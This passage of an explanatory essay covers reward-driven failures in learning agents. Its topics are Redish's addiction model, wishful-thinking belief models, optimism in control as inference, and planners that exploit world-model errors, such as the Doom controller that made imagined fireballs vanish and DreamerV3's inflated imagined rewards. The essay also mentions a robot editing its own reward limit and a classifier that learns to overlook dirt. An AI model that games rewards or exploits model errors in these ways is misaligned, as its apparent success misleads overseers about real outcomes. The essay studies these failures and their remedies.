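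Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that these values grow without limit in the brain, which adapts to repeated drug use. He therefore ran another version in which the effect of both R and D shrinks by 1% with every dose, which keeps all values finite. In the example above, the minimum error could then add no more than about 1.25 to the lever's value, however many doses followed.

### Tests of the model in rats

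Redish's model predicts that drugs should not show blocking. In blocking, an animal that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that is later presented with the tone. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no error to drive new learning. With a drug, the error never falls below D, so the light should gain value too.

In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish (2021) reviews how his predictions fared. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested his prediction that blocking would not occur with cocaine, but their rats did show blocking. In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) argued that cocaine was a poor choice of drug because it inhibits the firing of dopamine neurons as well as slowing the removal of dopamine. They repeated the test with nicotine, which enhances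 the brief bursts of firing that seem to carry the prediction error.

Jaffe and colleagues gave 134 rats either food or nicotine as a reward. In ten daily sessions, some rats received the reward together with a first cue, either a light or a tone, while others received the cue and the reward at separate times. All the rats then received the reward with a second cue in four more sessions. Finally, the rats could press a lever that turned on the second cue or an inactive lever. If they had learned nothing about the second cue, they should have pressed the two levers about equally often.

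The rats showed blocking when the reward was food. The second cue's share of presses was 0.59 if the first cue had already predicted the food, and 0.69 if it had not. With nicotine, the shares were 0.57 and 0.55, which did not differ significantly. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that nicotine resists blocking, but their evidence is weak. Neither nicotine group scored significantly above 0.5, so the rats may have learned too little about the second cue for blocking to show. The direct test of whether the pattern differed between food and nicotine was also not significant (p = 0.08).

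The seven rats in the nicotine group that had responded most to the first cue scored 0.74 for the second cue, although the first cue should have blocked it. The eight rats in the food group that had responded most to the first cue scored 0.65. The standard deviation was about 0.2 in both groups, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

Redish describes the result more favourably. According to his review, most rats showed normal blocking with nicotine, while the high responders showed blocking with food but not with nicotine. But each rat received only one of the two rewards, and the nicotine group as a whole showed no significant blocking.

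Two other predictions had mixed results. The model implies that a trained animal has two dopamine surges, one at the cue and another when the drug arrives. Aragona and colleagues observed both in 2009, but in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. The model also implies that every additional dose makes the drug more valuable. In 2010, Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The remaining lever should still have gained value, but the results did not fit.

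These results count against the model as a general account of drug use. Redish suggests that it may still describe the minority of animals that lose control of their intake. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), by other researchers, adds to the model a reward threshold that rises after long exposure to the drug, and also discusses a blocking effect for cocaine. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* makes the broader criticism that models of this kind may not match what people with addictions experience.

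### What bounds, discounting and horizons prevent

Designers can limit the reward at each step, discount later rewards, or make the agent plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. These choices prevent different failures.

| Design choice | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum reward per step | One huge reward outweighs all others | The agent seizes the maximum and protects it; endless rewards add up to infinity |
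| Discounting | Endless bounded rewards add up to infinity | A huge reward far in the future still dominates |
| Fixed planning horizon | The agent pursues rewards beyond the horizon | The agent comes within range by accident |

A maximum limits an agent's reward only if the agent cannot raise it. Ring and Orseau build the limit into the utility function, so no output from the delusion box can count for more than 1. But a robot could raise a limit set in a program that it can edit.

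If the reward at each step is at most 1, the total is at most 100 with a discount factor of 0.99, and at most 6 with a horizon of six steps. Without a maximum reward, the total can be infinite even with the same discount factor, for example if the reward doubles at every step.

Strong discounting and short horizons also weaken the incentive to guard a reward supply, but they make the agent neglect the future in its ordinary work. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir tried to produce this kind of failure in the game Snake. They added a "drug" seed that gave more immediate reward than a normal seed but made the snake grow faster, so the rest of the game was harder. The trained agents ate slightly more drugs than normal seeds and scored lower than agents in a baseline game. But the drug had no effect in the baseline, so those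 agents also had an easier game. Behzadan and colleagues based their analysis on Redish's model, but their drug is an ordinary finite reward that learning can predict, so its value does not grow without bound.

None of the three choices would stop the learned value from growing in Redish's model. The reward there is already small, and discounting it does not lower the minimum error each dose produces. Designers would have to let the error return to zero, make the drug's effect fade, as Redish did, or limit the learned value itself.

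## What happens to beliefs when reward is allowed to shape them?

In Redish's model of addiction, a faulty signal inflates a drug's value, but the animal still perceives the lever and the dose correctly. Reward can also distort perception, as when it trains the cleaning robot's classifier to overlook dirt.

### Why people can see lions

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents the problem in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, taking it from a dialogue between the AI researchers Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo. Suppose someone travels to a country full of lions and is mauled by one. They should become less likely to make such plans again, and ordinary reinforcement learning has this effect because it lowers the weight of a plan that turns out worse than expected.

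Now suppose they merely see a lion. Their visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes images, identifies it correctly, and they run away, terrified. If the same learning rule governed the visual cortex, this unpleasant experience would weaken whatever identified the lion. After enough encounters, the person would stop recognizing lions, and one would eventually kill them.

Alexander concludes that the brain has two types of region. Reward improves the regions that control behaviour, but it would spoil those that form beliefs, so the brain must train those differently. He admits that the distinction is fuzzy. If a yellowish blob appears at the edge of your vision, turning your head to check is a behaviour, but its purpose is to learn something, and what you learn may be unpleasant. Most people would turn their heads, yet many who suspect that they are behind on their taxes avoid opening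 the program that would tell them. Alexander speculates that the brain handles an unfamiliar problem like tax partly with regions that reward can train. If it used only those regions, people could convince themselves that their taxes were done, and no letter saying otherwise would change their minds, but if those regions did 5% of the work, people might just learn not to check.

Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* quotes a commenter called Fox, who argued that reinforcement learning compares the actions available in the same state, not a day with a lion to a day without one. If there is a lion, running away is better than staying. An agent that cannot observe the state directly should act on its beliefs, provided it has formed them from the evidence by Bayes' rule. Accurate beliefs are then the most rewarding to act on, so reward could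 in principle train the visual cortex to recognise lions.

Some invented numbers show when this works. Suppose the fright of seeing a lion carries a penalty of 1, being mauled carries a penalty of 100, and an unseen lion attacks 10% of the time. The average penalty is then 1 for seeing the lion and 10 for failing to see it, so a learner that counts total reward will learn to see. But if the learner discounts each later step by 10%, an attack that comes 22 or more steps later has an expected penalty below 1, and the learner will favor blindness. Several commenters explained the tax case by this kind of delay, since a tax authority may take years to act while a lion attacks within minutes.

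Alexander doubted that delay explains everything. He imagined someone who buys Bitcoin, checks the price every day and dies without selling. A green upward arrow makes this person feel rich, and a red downward arrow makes them feel poor. Seeing the arrow correctly never brings them a later reward, but they never begin to see red arrows as green. Alexander allowed that reward might shape vision only through broad principles, so that it could not change how one arrow looks without damaging sight in other ways.

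The two sides disagree mainly about where the reward comes from. Let s be the true state, ŝ the state the agent perceives, and a the action it takes as a result. Its reward can then have two parts:

total reward = F(ŝ) + M(s, a)

F is the pleasure or fright that comes from the perception alone, and M is what the world then does to the agent. Fox's reply holds when differences in M outweigh differences in F and the agent can trace the differences in M to what it perceived. The lion argument holds when F dominates, as it does for the Bitcoin owner, for whom M is zero.

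M is also zero for the cleaning robot when reward trains its classifier. Foresight would not help this robot, because a stain it overlooks never reduces its reward. The designers would have to base the reward on the actual state of the floor, for instance by sending an inspector.

### Beliefs chosen for their utility

*Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019) models an agent that chooses its beliefs. The agent enjoys looking forward to good outcomes and dreads bad ones, so it has a reason to believe that good outcomes are likely. But it can't believe just anything, because the model penalizes beliefs that conflict with the evidence.

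Let p(w) be the true probability of outcome w, u(w) its utility, and b(w) the probability that the agent chooses to assign to it. The agent maximises

Σ b(w) u(w) − (1/θ) Σ b(w) ln[b(w)/p(w)]

The first sum is the expected utility according to the agent's own beliefs. The second is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, which is zero when b equals p and positive otherwise. The parameter θ (unrelated to the reward program's settings, which used the same letter earlier) sets how easily the agent can distort its beliefs. The penalty for any distortion becomes infinite as θ approaches zero and vanishes as θ grows without limit.

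To find the best beliefs, define

b*(w) = p(w) exp(θu(w)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(w) exp(θu(w))

Substituting this into the agent's objective turns it into

(1/θ) × [ln Z − relative entropy of b from b*]

ln Z does not depend on b, so the agent does best by choosing b = b*, which makes the relative entropy zero. Its belief is therefore the true probability, multiplied by exp(θ × utility) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Caplin and Leahy derive the same formula by calculus. At b = b*, the objective equals (ln Z)/θ.

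Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of winning a gamble. Winning has a utility of 0 and losing has a utility of −5, so the true expected utility is −4.5.

| θ | Belief in winning | Expected utility under that belief | Cost of the distortion | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −4.50 | 0 | −4.50 |
| 0.2 | 23% | −3.84 | 0.37 | −4.21 |
| 1 | 94% | −0.29 | 1.96 | −2.24 |
| 2 | 99.96% | −0.002 | 1.15 | −1.15 |

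At θ = 1, the agent believes it has about a 94% chance of winning a gamble that it loses nine times out of ten. The true odds of winning are 1 to 9, and the agent multiplies them by exp(θ × 5), or about 148, which gives odds of about 16.5 to 1.

Caplin and Leahy describe their model as more restrained, writing that wishful thinking is not magical thinking and that "low probability events remain low probability". They are right that impossible events stay impossible, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. But an unlikely event stays unlikely only if θ times the difference in utility is small. In the gamble, the belief in winning passes 50% once θ exceeds 0.44. Even in the example they plot, where θ times the difference is 2, an event with a true probability of 10% gets a belief of 45%.

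These beliefs affect what the agent does. In one of their examples, a task costs 1 if the agent does it now. If the agent waits, it is equally likely to be free later, when the task will cost 0.5, or busy, when it will cost 2. Waiting has a true expected cost of 1.25, so an objective agent acts at once. With θ = 1, the wishful agent believes it has an 82% chance of being free, puts the cost of waiting at 0.77, and delays. Including the cost of distorting the belief raises the cost of waiting to 0.99, which is still just low enough for the agent to delay.

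This objective penalises the agent for holding implausible beliefs, but not for the later consequences of acting on them. Caplin and Leahy contrast this with a model that Akerlof and Dickens published in 1982, in which a worker in a dangerous industry plays down the risk of an accident to reduce fear. That worker may then go without safety equipment, and takes this into account, using the true probabilities, when choosing what to believe. In the lion example, Akerlof and Dickens's worker would count both the fright and the risk of being mauled. Caplin and Leahy's agent counts the fright and the difficulty of ignoring the evidence of a lion, but not the mauling.

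Checking the agent's logic may not reveal the problem. In another version of the model, the agent chooses how to interpret each new signal, and it tends to read the signal as support for what it already believes. It then correctly uses Bayes' rule to combine that interpretation with its earlier beliefs. Two such agents with opposite opinions can see the same evidence and both become more confident.

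### Optimism in control as inference

The same reweighting appears in control as inference, a branch of reinforcement learning that was not designed to model wishful thinking. It treats choosing an action as a probability problem. The agent assumes that things will go well and works out which actions it probably took, rather than searching for the action with the most reward.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the method. He adds to each time step a variable that is either "optimal" or "not optimal", and sets

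probability of "optimal" = exp(reward)

This is a valid probability if rewards are never above zero, which designers can ensure by subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward. The agent then assumes that every step was optimal and applies Bayes' rule. Each sequence of states and actions gets a probability proportional to its ordinary probability times exp(total reward), which is the wishful thinker's formula with θ = 1.

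This causes no trouble if each action has only one possible result. There is then nothing to be optimistic about, and the sequence with the most reward is simply the most probable one. When results depend on chance, the value of an action comes out as

Q = reward + ln(average of exp(V(next state)))

where V is the value of the next state. An ordinary agent would use the average of V itself. As Levine points out, one very good outcome can dominate his version of the calculation even if terrible outcomes are more likely.

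Suppose the agent can take the gamble or accept a certain −2.5. A win is always labelled optimal, because exp(0) = 1. A loss is labelled optimal with probability exp(−5), or 0.7%. The gamble therefore has a 10.6% chance of getting the label, and its score is ln(0.106) = −2.24. The certain option has a chance of exp(−2.5), or 8.2%, and a score of −2.5. The agent prefers the gamble, although the gamble's true mean reward is −4.5.

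The agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(score), so it takes the higher-scoring option, the gamble, 56% of the time. If the designers multiply all rewards by ten, which normally makes this kind of agent more decisive, it gambles almost every time.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule correctly. If someone told you that the gamble had been labelled optimal, you should be 94% sure that it was a win. The error is to treat this figure as a forecast. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) makes the same point, that conditioning on success favours sequences in which chance events go the agent's way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the resulting optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature".

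Conditioning on success also changes what the agent believes about the present. In Levine's equations, it changes the distribution over the initial state as well as the effects of actions. If a robot is unsure whether the floor is clean, and gets a reward of 0 for a clean floor and −5 for a dirty one, the arithmetic is the same as for the gamble. A robot with good evidence that the floor is 90% likely to be dirty becomes 94% confident that it is already clean.

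Levine attributes the fault to an assumption that the agent can partly control the dynamics, meaning the probabilities of what happens after each action. The agent incurs a penalty for departing from the true probabilities, as the wishful thinker does for holding implausible beliefs. An agent with even slight control over the dynamics would use it to remove unlikely disasters from its risky plans, but a real agent has no such control, so the disasters still happen.

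His repair is to fix the initial state and the dynamics at their original probabilities and to optimise only the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses actions. The value of an action then becomes

Q = reward + average of V(next state)

The gamble now scores −4.5 against −2.5 for the certain option. The agent takes it only 12% of the time, and almost never if the designers multiply the rewards by ten. The agent remains optimistic about its own future actions because V still gives most weight to the best action in each state. This is reasonable, since the agent will choose those actions.

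Levine shows that fixing the dynamics is a case of structured variational inference, a standard technique that looks for the closest match to a distribution among those of a restricted form. The step is therefore not an arbitrary exception to the rules of inference, though it may look like one, and Levine himself first calls it "a bit unsatisfying." The restriction separates the modules by letting reward change the policy but not the agent's beliefs about the world. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces practical methods such as Soft Actor-Critic, a well-known learning algorithm, to this repaired version of inference.

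The protection depends on the restriction staying in place. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) finds that when the optimisation can adjust the dynamics along with the policy, the best-fitting dynamics again shift probability towards valuable states. The restriction also doesn't make the agent's world model accurate. It only holds the dynamics to the model's predictions, so a planner can still exploit errors in a model learned from data without any influence from reward.

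### How desire gets around the barrier

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that the brain has a similar but incomplete restriction. In *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, he points out that people do not spend all day opening their wallets in the hope of finding them full of cash. He explains that the brain's world model constantly predicts sensory input and changes when a prediction is wrong, while reward trains decisions. Someone who opens an empty wallet therefore comes to believe that it is empty, however much they wanted the money.

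But a person decides where to go, what to read and what to pay attention to, and these decisions determine the sensory data that trains the world model. Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He couldn't adopt this belief by willpower, but he could search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top 50, and avoid thinking about what he was doing. His world model would then learn the belief from the stories in the usual way.

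The last step in this recipe is essential. Someone who searches for stories about violent socialists will find 50 of them whether or not socialists are unusually violent, so the stories are almost no evidence either way. A perfect Bayesian would account for how it had selected them and would hardly change its mind. Such an agent can't expect to push its beliefs in a chosen direction by deciding where to look. If the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the kitchen is dirty, it should expect its probability after looking to be 50% on average. It can stay uncertain by avoiding the kitchen, but it can't make itself confident that the kitchen is clean. Fox's reply to the lion argument also depended on the agent's beliefs following Bayes' rule. Alexander answered with a story about his diet. While walking through a friend's kitchen, he looked for brownies along the edge of the counter but avoided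 looking where they were most likely to be.

Desire also affects which thoughts people pursue. Byrnes uses the term valence for the brain's ongoing judgement of whether a thought is attractive or unattractive, and he thinks people tend to continue attractive thoughts and drop unattractive ones. Someone working out how to open a coconut keeps picturing it open, and the appeal of that thought keeps them searching. Someone looking for flaws in their own design has to keep imagining that it fails, which is unpleasant, so they are likely to give up early. This may be why organisations assign the job to a separate team that wants to find flaws.

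Byrnes acknowledges that anxious people are an exception. A parent whose child is late home may think of one disaster after another without wanting any of them to be true. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, which anxiety captures the way an itch does. In a comment on Alexander's post, he also suggested that visual attention may have its own reward signal, which responds to anything scary or exciting, so noticing a lion would be rewarded.

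Byrnes expects motivated reasoning to be weakest where mistakes have quick and personal consequences. Few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong, while a false belief about politics rarely has consequences for the believer. This fits the division of reward into F and M, except that reward here trains the habit of checking instead of the perception itself.

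He also thinks that a capable AI would have the same weakness. If it can use its full intelligence to decide what to study and think about, its desires will influence what it learns. If it can't, he doubts that it could do original science as well as people do. This doubt is a judgement about what science requires, and he doesn't prove it. He expects the problem to be manageable because a sufficiently intelligent system would recognise the value of accurate beliefs and develop habits to protect them, as some people do.

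### Evidence from people

*Motivation biases behavior but not perception* supports the idea that desire works mainly by influencing where people choose to look. Its four experiments tracked participants' gaze and separated what participants saw from how they tended to respond. Value changed both their responses and where they looked. Where they looked explained the differences in how well they perceived things and how they interpreted ambiguous images, without the need to assume that value altered perception directly.

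Choosing what to sample can also preserve a false belief that nobody wants. *The road not taken* reports two experiments that gave participants a mistaken impression of some options and then tested whether it would last. The impression lasted in the experiment where outcomes were either losses or neutral. Participants there often avoided losing money, which helped sustain their poor opinion of the option they had encountered least often. The impression did not last in an otherwise very similar experiment with gains, so the effect is not general.

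Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, found a more direct effect of fear. Across five experiments, 1,714 participants had to identify patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. They were less likely to identify the threatening patterns correctly. Higher incentives for accuracy reduced the effect only when extra mental effort could make the pattern clearer. If participants had been giving answers they knew to be wrong, higher incentives should have reduced the effect in every case.

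The effect was stronger when the patterns were more ambiguous, as the reweighting formula predicts. When θ times the difference in utility is 2, a hopeful agent raises a 50% chance to 88%, but a 1% chance only to 7%. The formula is less accurate for gains. It depends only on the difference between the two utilities, so a gain should distort beliefs as much as an equally large loss, but Engelmann and colleagues found no wishful thinking when participants stood to gain money. They concluded that negative emotions are an important cause. The formula could fit this result if anxiety made the threat of a loss much worse than the money alone, but it would then need a separate measurement of anxiety to predict anything.

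Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, proposes a different mechanism. In his model, the brain first estimates the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule, without any distortion. It then unconsciously decides which hypothesis to accept, much as Pascal recommended deciding whether to believe in God. Each choice has one value if the hypothesis is true and another if it is false. In his example, the probability that the climate is changing is 20%, and accepting this is worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false. The expected value of accepting it is

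0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

If accepting that climate change is a hoax has an expected value of 2, the person consciously believes in climate change, even though their unconscious estimate gives it only a one in five chance of being real. The head of an oil company might instead believe it is a hoax, because accepting climate change would be very expensive if it turned out to be false.

This model does not predict general optimism. Suppose the person would be 3 units happier if climate change were a hoax, whatever they believed about it. The expected value of each choice rises by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the decision stays the same. The decision depends on the consequence of accepting a hypothesis, while in Caplin and Leahy's model it is enough to want the hypothesis to be true. Rigoli considers the evidence for an optimism bias mixed, but the work he cites for this dates from 1995 to 2009. Engelmann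 and colleagues' more recent results favour some form of wishful thinking, at least about threats.

Rigoli's main evidence is a 2009 study by Harris and colleagues. Participants read about a child who picks and eats apples in an orchard where some are poisonous, and estimated the probability that the child would pick a poisonous one. In one version, the child's father could do nothing about the danger, while in the other he could hear the estimate and put up a fence. Participants gave higher estimates when the father could act, though the apples were equally dangerous in both versions. An explanation based on the consequences of errors fits this result well, because a low estimate could lead to the child's death only if the father could respond to it.

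The result does not show that the participants' beliefs had changed. Their estimate served as a warning to the father, and people might exaggerate a warning without changing their own view of the risk. A 1968 study by Knox and Inkster, which Caplin and Leahy cite, avoids this problem because nothing depended on the answers. People at a racetrack who had just placed a bet gave their horse better odds than people still waiting in line to bet.

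Very large incentives are a problem for both Rigoli's model and the reweighting formula. If someone offered a person a billion dollars to believe that Putin is the president of the United States, a simple expected-value calculation would favour the belief despite its tiny probability. Rigoli avoids this by assuming that values level off below a fixed maximum. The same assumption would limit Caplin and Leahy's agent. If its utilities differ by at most B, it can multiply the odds of one outcome against another by at most exp(θB).

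## How can a planner pursue success that exists only in its own model?

Even with Levine's repair, a planner can exploit errors in its world model. Suppose the cleaning robot has rarely driven over a wet floor, and its world model wrongly predicts that one pass over a wet floor removes every stain. A planner that relies on this model will send the robot over wet floors all day. The model's mistake makes this bad plan look good, even though the planner has not rewritten any other module and reward has not distorted the model.

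Researchers call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026), which proposes using preferences to repair world models, describes how a policy can exploit transitions that the model predicts wrongly to earn high returns that do not carry over to the real environment. A learned value function has the same weakness, since a planner will head for any state whose value the function overestimates. Reward gaming is different because the agent actually receives the reward, as the robot that tips over the waste basket does.

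### How a search selects errors

Suppose the robot compares several plans for cleaning the office, and each would really earn 50 points. The world model's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The robot picks the plan with the highest estimate.

| Plans compared | Average estimate for the chosen plan | True value |
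|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 65 | 50 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 50 |

Each estimate is unbiased, but picking the highest one favours plans with large positive errors. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Here all the plans are equally good, so the only harm is that the robot becomes overconfident. Searching can still be worthwhile when some plans are better than others. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 10, the best-looking of 100 plans has, on average, an estimate of about 85 and a true value of about 68.

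Rare but very large errors are more dangerous. Suppose that one plan in a million is worthless but gets an estimate of 500. A robot that compares 100 random plans has a 0.01% chance of finding one. A robot that compares ten million will almost certainly find one, and will choose it because no ordinary plan has an estimate close to 500. Improving the planner without changing the world model can therefore make the robot perform worse.

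The robot could correct for the curse by moving every estimate towards the average, 50. If errors and true values vary equally, it should halve each estimate's distance from 50. This makes its forecasts accurate but does not change its choice, because the plans stay in the same order. To choose better, the robot would have to know which estimates are least reliable, but its search would then favour plans whose reliability it had misjudged.

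The forum post *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* gives an example from chess. When two strong programs play each other, both sometimes estimate that they have a small advantage. Each program steers towards positions it rates highly, so the game tends to reach positions where their estimates disagree.

### The monsters that stopped firing

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside its own learned model of a scenario from the shooting game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An agent solves the task if it averages more than 750 over 100 games.

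Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had three parts. A perception network compressed each frame of the game into 64 numbers. A world model with about 1.7 million adjustable weights predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A controller with only 1,088 weights chose the moves.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train the perception network and the world model. They then evolved the controller inside the world model, favouring versions that survived longest in imagined games, and tested it in the real game. One attraction of this method is speed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, points out that learned models can run faster than many conventional training environments.

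In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing any shots in some games. If a fireball began to form, the player's movements made it disappear, though the real game has no such rule. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that the world model is often wrong in situations unlike its training data, and that a controller can reach those situations. The controller also received the world model's internal state as input, which they compared to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

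Adjusting the temperature, which controls how random the world model's predictions are, made such tricks harder to find. The table shows the average scores and their spread.

| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

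For comparison, random play scored 210 ± 108 in the real game, and the best agent on a public leaderboard scored 820 ± 58.

The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation than the largest gap, because they depended on how the player moved. The largest gap came at a temperature of 0.10, where the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the player did, so nearly any controller would have achieved a perfect score without finding a trick.

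Raising the temperature adds randomness, which makes a trick less reliable if it depends on an exact response from the world model. At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the controller did better in reality than in training. At 1.30, the imagined game was so hard that the controller learned less, although its real scores also varied less. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the controllers in the real game to find the best temperature, because the imagined scores were highest at 0.10 and fell as the temperature rose.

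### Models that rank policies in the wrong order

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, studied whether a better world model would prevent exploitation. Let J(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns in the real world, and let Ĵ(π) be the total that the world model predicts for it. By their definition, the model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

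J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

A model is exploitable if it rates one policy above another that actually earns more reward. This definition depends on how the model orders the policies, not on the size of its errors. A model that predicts exactly half the true reward for every policy is badly wrong but not exploitable, because it still orders them correctly. Even predictions accurate to within 1% can put two policies with similar rewards in the wrong order.

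Their main theorem implies that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable if the agent can adjust its policy freely. It applies when the available policies include at least one policy together with every small adjustment to its action probabilities, and when some policies are better than others, both in reality and according to the model. The model is then exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in exactly the right order.

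The proof is based on how small changes to a policy affect J and Ĵ. Each policy has a direction of change that raises J fastest and a direction that raises Ĵ fastest. If these directions differ, some small change raises Ĵ while lowering J, so Ĵ ranks the policies before and after the change in the opposite order from J. This is avoidable only if the directions match for every policy, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that the two rankings are then identical.

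The theorem still applies if the agent considers only policies whose reward is within some small distance of the best achievable, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

But an exploitable model does not necessarily lead the agent to choose a much worse policy. The two policies it ranks in the wrong order might differ only trivially, or both might be mediocre while the model still ranks the best policy first. Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge that small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a safety concern, so they also consider a tolerance, ε. With it, they count a reversal only if one policy is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the model.

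With this tolerance, there is a planning horizon within which exploitation is impossible. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, for any action in any state. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The safe horizon is compared with the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is its discount factor. With a tolerance of one point, the safe horizon is 11 steps when δ is 1% and 101 steps when δ is 0.01%. A model must therefore be a hundred times as accurate for the agent to look about nine times as far ahead.

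The formula uses the model's worst error, even if the agent rarely encounters it. A model that is completely wrong about one action in one state has a δ of 1, which reduces the safe horizon to two steps at the same tolerance. Learned models often have such errors where they lack data, so the guarantee is hard to use in practice. The results also cover only environments with finitely many states and actions.

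The definition of model exploitation follows a 2022 definition of reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues, in which two reward functions rank a pair of policies differently. Reward hacking in this sense corresponds most closely to reward gaming. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. Suppose a faulty world model makes policy B look better than policy A when A is actually better. Designers could produce the same mistake in a correctly modelled world with a reward function that favours whatever B does more often than A.

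Some failures caused by a mistaken reward could not be caused by an error in the world model. Suppose a robot should get a point whenever it presses the left button, whatever happens next, but its designers reward the right button by mistake. No error in the world model could lead to the same failure, because the reward does not depend on the consequences of pressing a button.

The two problems also differ when the agent has only a finite list of policies. Under mild conditions, designers can always find an imperfect reward function that does not reverse the order of any pair on the list. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no such guarantee for world models. Their counterexample is harmless, though, because it consists of three policies that every possible world model ranks correctly.

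### Planners that aim for impossible outcomes

In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner learned to move a cube with a simulated robot arm. It trained inside a fixed world model, which sometimes predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even though the grasp missed. A better search could not fix this, because the planner was aiming for an outcome that could not happen.

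To remedy this, the researchers let the planner fail in the actual simulation, retrained the world model on what happened, and then retrained the planner inside the corrected model. With the world model LeWM, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% on the harder tasks and from 92.7% to 95.0% on the easier ones. With another world model, PLDM, it rose from 66.6% to 84.8% on the harder tasks and from 85.3% to 93.3% on the easier ones. The researchers tried two rounds of retraining and reported whichever did better on validation tests. False grasps became much less common, but it remains unclear when the planner will start exploiting the model's errors again.

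An impossible target can be hard to unlearn. If a robot's value function overrates a spot inside a wall, the robot can't reach the spot to find out what it is worth. Its world model has to learn from repeated failures that the robot cannot get there.

A commenter on the forum post about optimization argued that people and companies succeed despite poor models because they try things and correct their mistakes, as when companies learn to pay less tax over time. The retraining results support this, but missed grasps in a simulation do almost no harm, and learning from failure is of little use if the first attempt does irreversible damage.

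Designers can also keep the search close to familiar behaviour. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) starts from an existing policy's action and considers variations on it. The variations must differ enough to correct the policy's mistakes, but strange actions lead to situations the world model has not learned to predict. This restriction reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it.

Not every planner shows the problem. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on a task in which the agent swings a jointed pendulum upright, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. This is probably because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step, which fits the theorem about safe horizons. But this was a single task, and the model might be less accurate on others.

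### What Dreamer blocks

Dreamer is a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues that learn a world model from recorded experience. The model learns to predict observations, rewards and whether an episode will continue. The value function and decision module train on sequences that the world model generates. The signals that train the decision module to seek reward do not change the world model's weights.

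Dreamer's world model uses reward only as a prediction target. Training corrects overestimates as well as underestimates, so it doesn't favor predictions that make the future look better. The cleaning robot's classifier lacked this protection because it was trained to increase reward, and it learned to overlook dirt.

Ha and Schmidhuber kept reward even further from their world model in a separate car-racing experiment, where neither it nor the perception network received any information about reward. As a result, the perception network had no signal for which details mattered. It reproduced the brick pattern on the walls in Doom, but not the road tiles that the car had to drive over. They suggested that training the network together with a model that predicts rewards might help, although the network would then be harder to reuse for other tasks.

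Stopping the decision module's training signals from changing the world model prevents wishful predictions, but the decision module can still exploit the model's errors. The controller in Doom never changed its world model, but it still found the vanishing fireballs. The first version of Dreamer passes the decision module's training signal backwards through the world model, without changing it, to calculate how to adjust each action to raise the predicted reward. This makes learning efficient, but it can also lead the agent to actions whose rewards the model overestimates. The value function learns from the same imagined rewards, so it learns the world model's mistakes too.

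The agent's choices still determine what experience trains the world model, as with Byrnes's selective reader. An agent that pursues an imaginary reward gathers evidence that the reward is not there, but the model can stay wrong about places the agent never visits.

*When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) reports a large gap between imagined and real rewards in DreamerV3. The agent had to guide a simulated four-legged robot through a maze, where it rarely received any reward. The table gives averages over five training runs.

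| Training steps | Average imagined reward | Average recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 |
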